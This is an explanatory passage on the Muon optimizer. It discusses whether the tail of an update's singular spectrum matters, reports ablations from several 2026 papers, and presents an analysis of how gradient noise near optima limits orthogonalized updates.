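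Replacing the dropped directions with random ones would be a stronger test. The update would keep its size and flat spectrum but lose the tail's information. If training worked equally well, that information would not explain Muon's advantage.

The tail's singular values need not be exactly equal. *Muon is Not That Special* (2026) reports that random or even inverted singular values work as well as Muon's. These updates still use the gradient's singular directions, and the spike no longer dominates the update, so this result does not show that the tail is unnecessary. *HTMuon* (2026) reports that setting every singular value to exactly 1 worked worse on C4 than the Newton–Schulz approximation. It attributes the difference to noise in the weakest directions, which Newton–Schulz weights somewhat less.

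Noise matters most near the end of training. Xie (2026), in *Muon Under Gradient Noise and the Limits of Orthogonalization Near Optima*, shows that when Gaussian noise dominates the gradient, Muon's average update is proportional to the true gradient. For example, the spectral update of a 1 × 1 matrix is its sign, so each update has size 1. With noise of standard deviation 1, the average update is 0.08 when the true gradient is 0.1, and 0.16 when it is 0.2.

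When noise dominates, Muon no longer equalises average progress along strong and weak signal directions. Momentum SGD with a suitable learning rate makes the same average progress as Muon, but Muon adds noise that raises the final loss in Xie's local quadratic model. Simulations and measurements on transformer gradients at fixed weights support the analysis, which suggests switching to momentum SGD once noise dominates.
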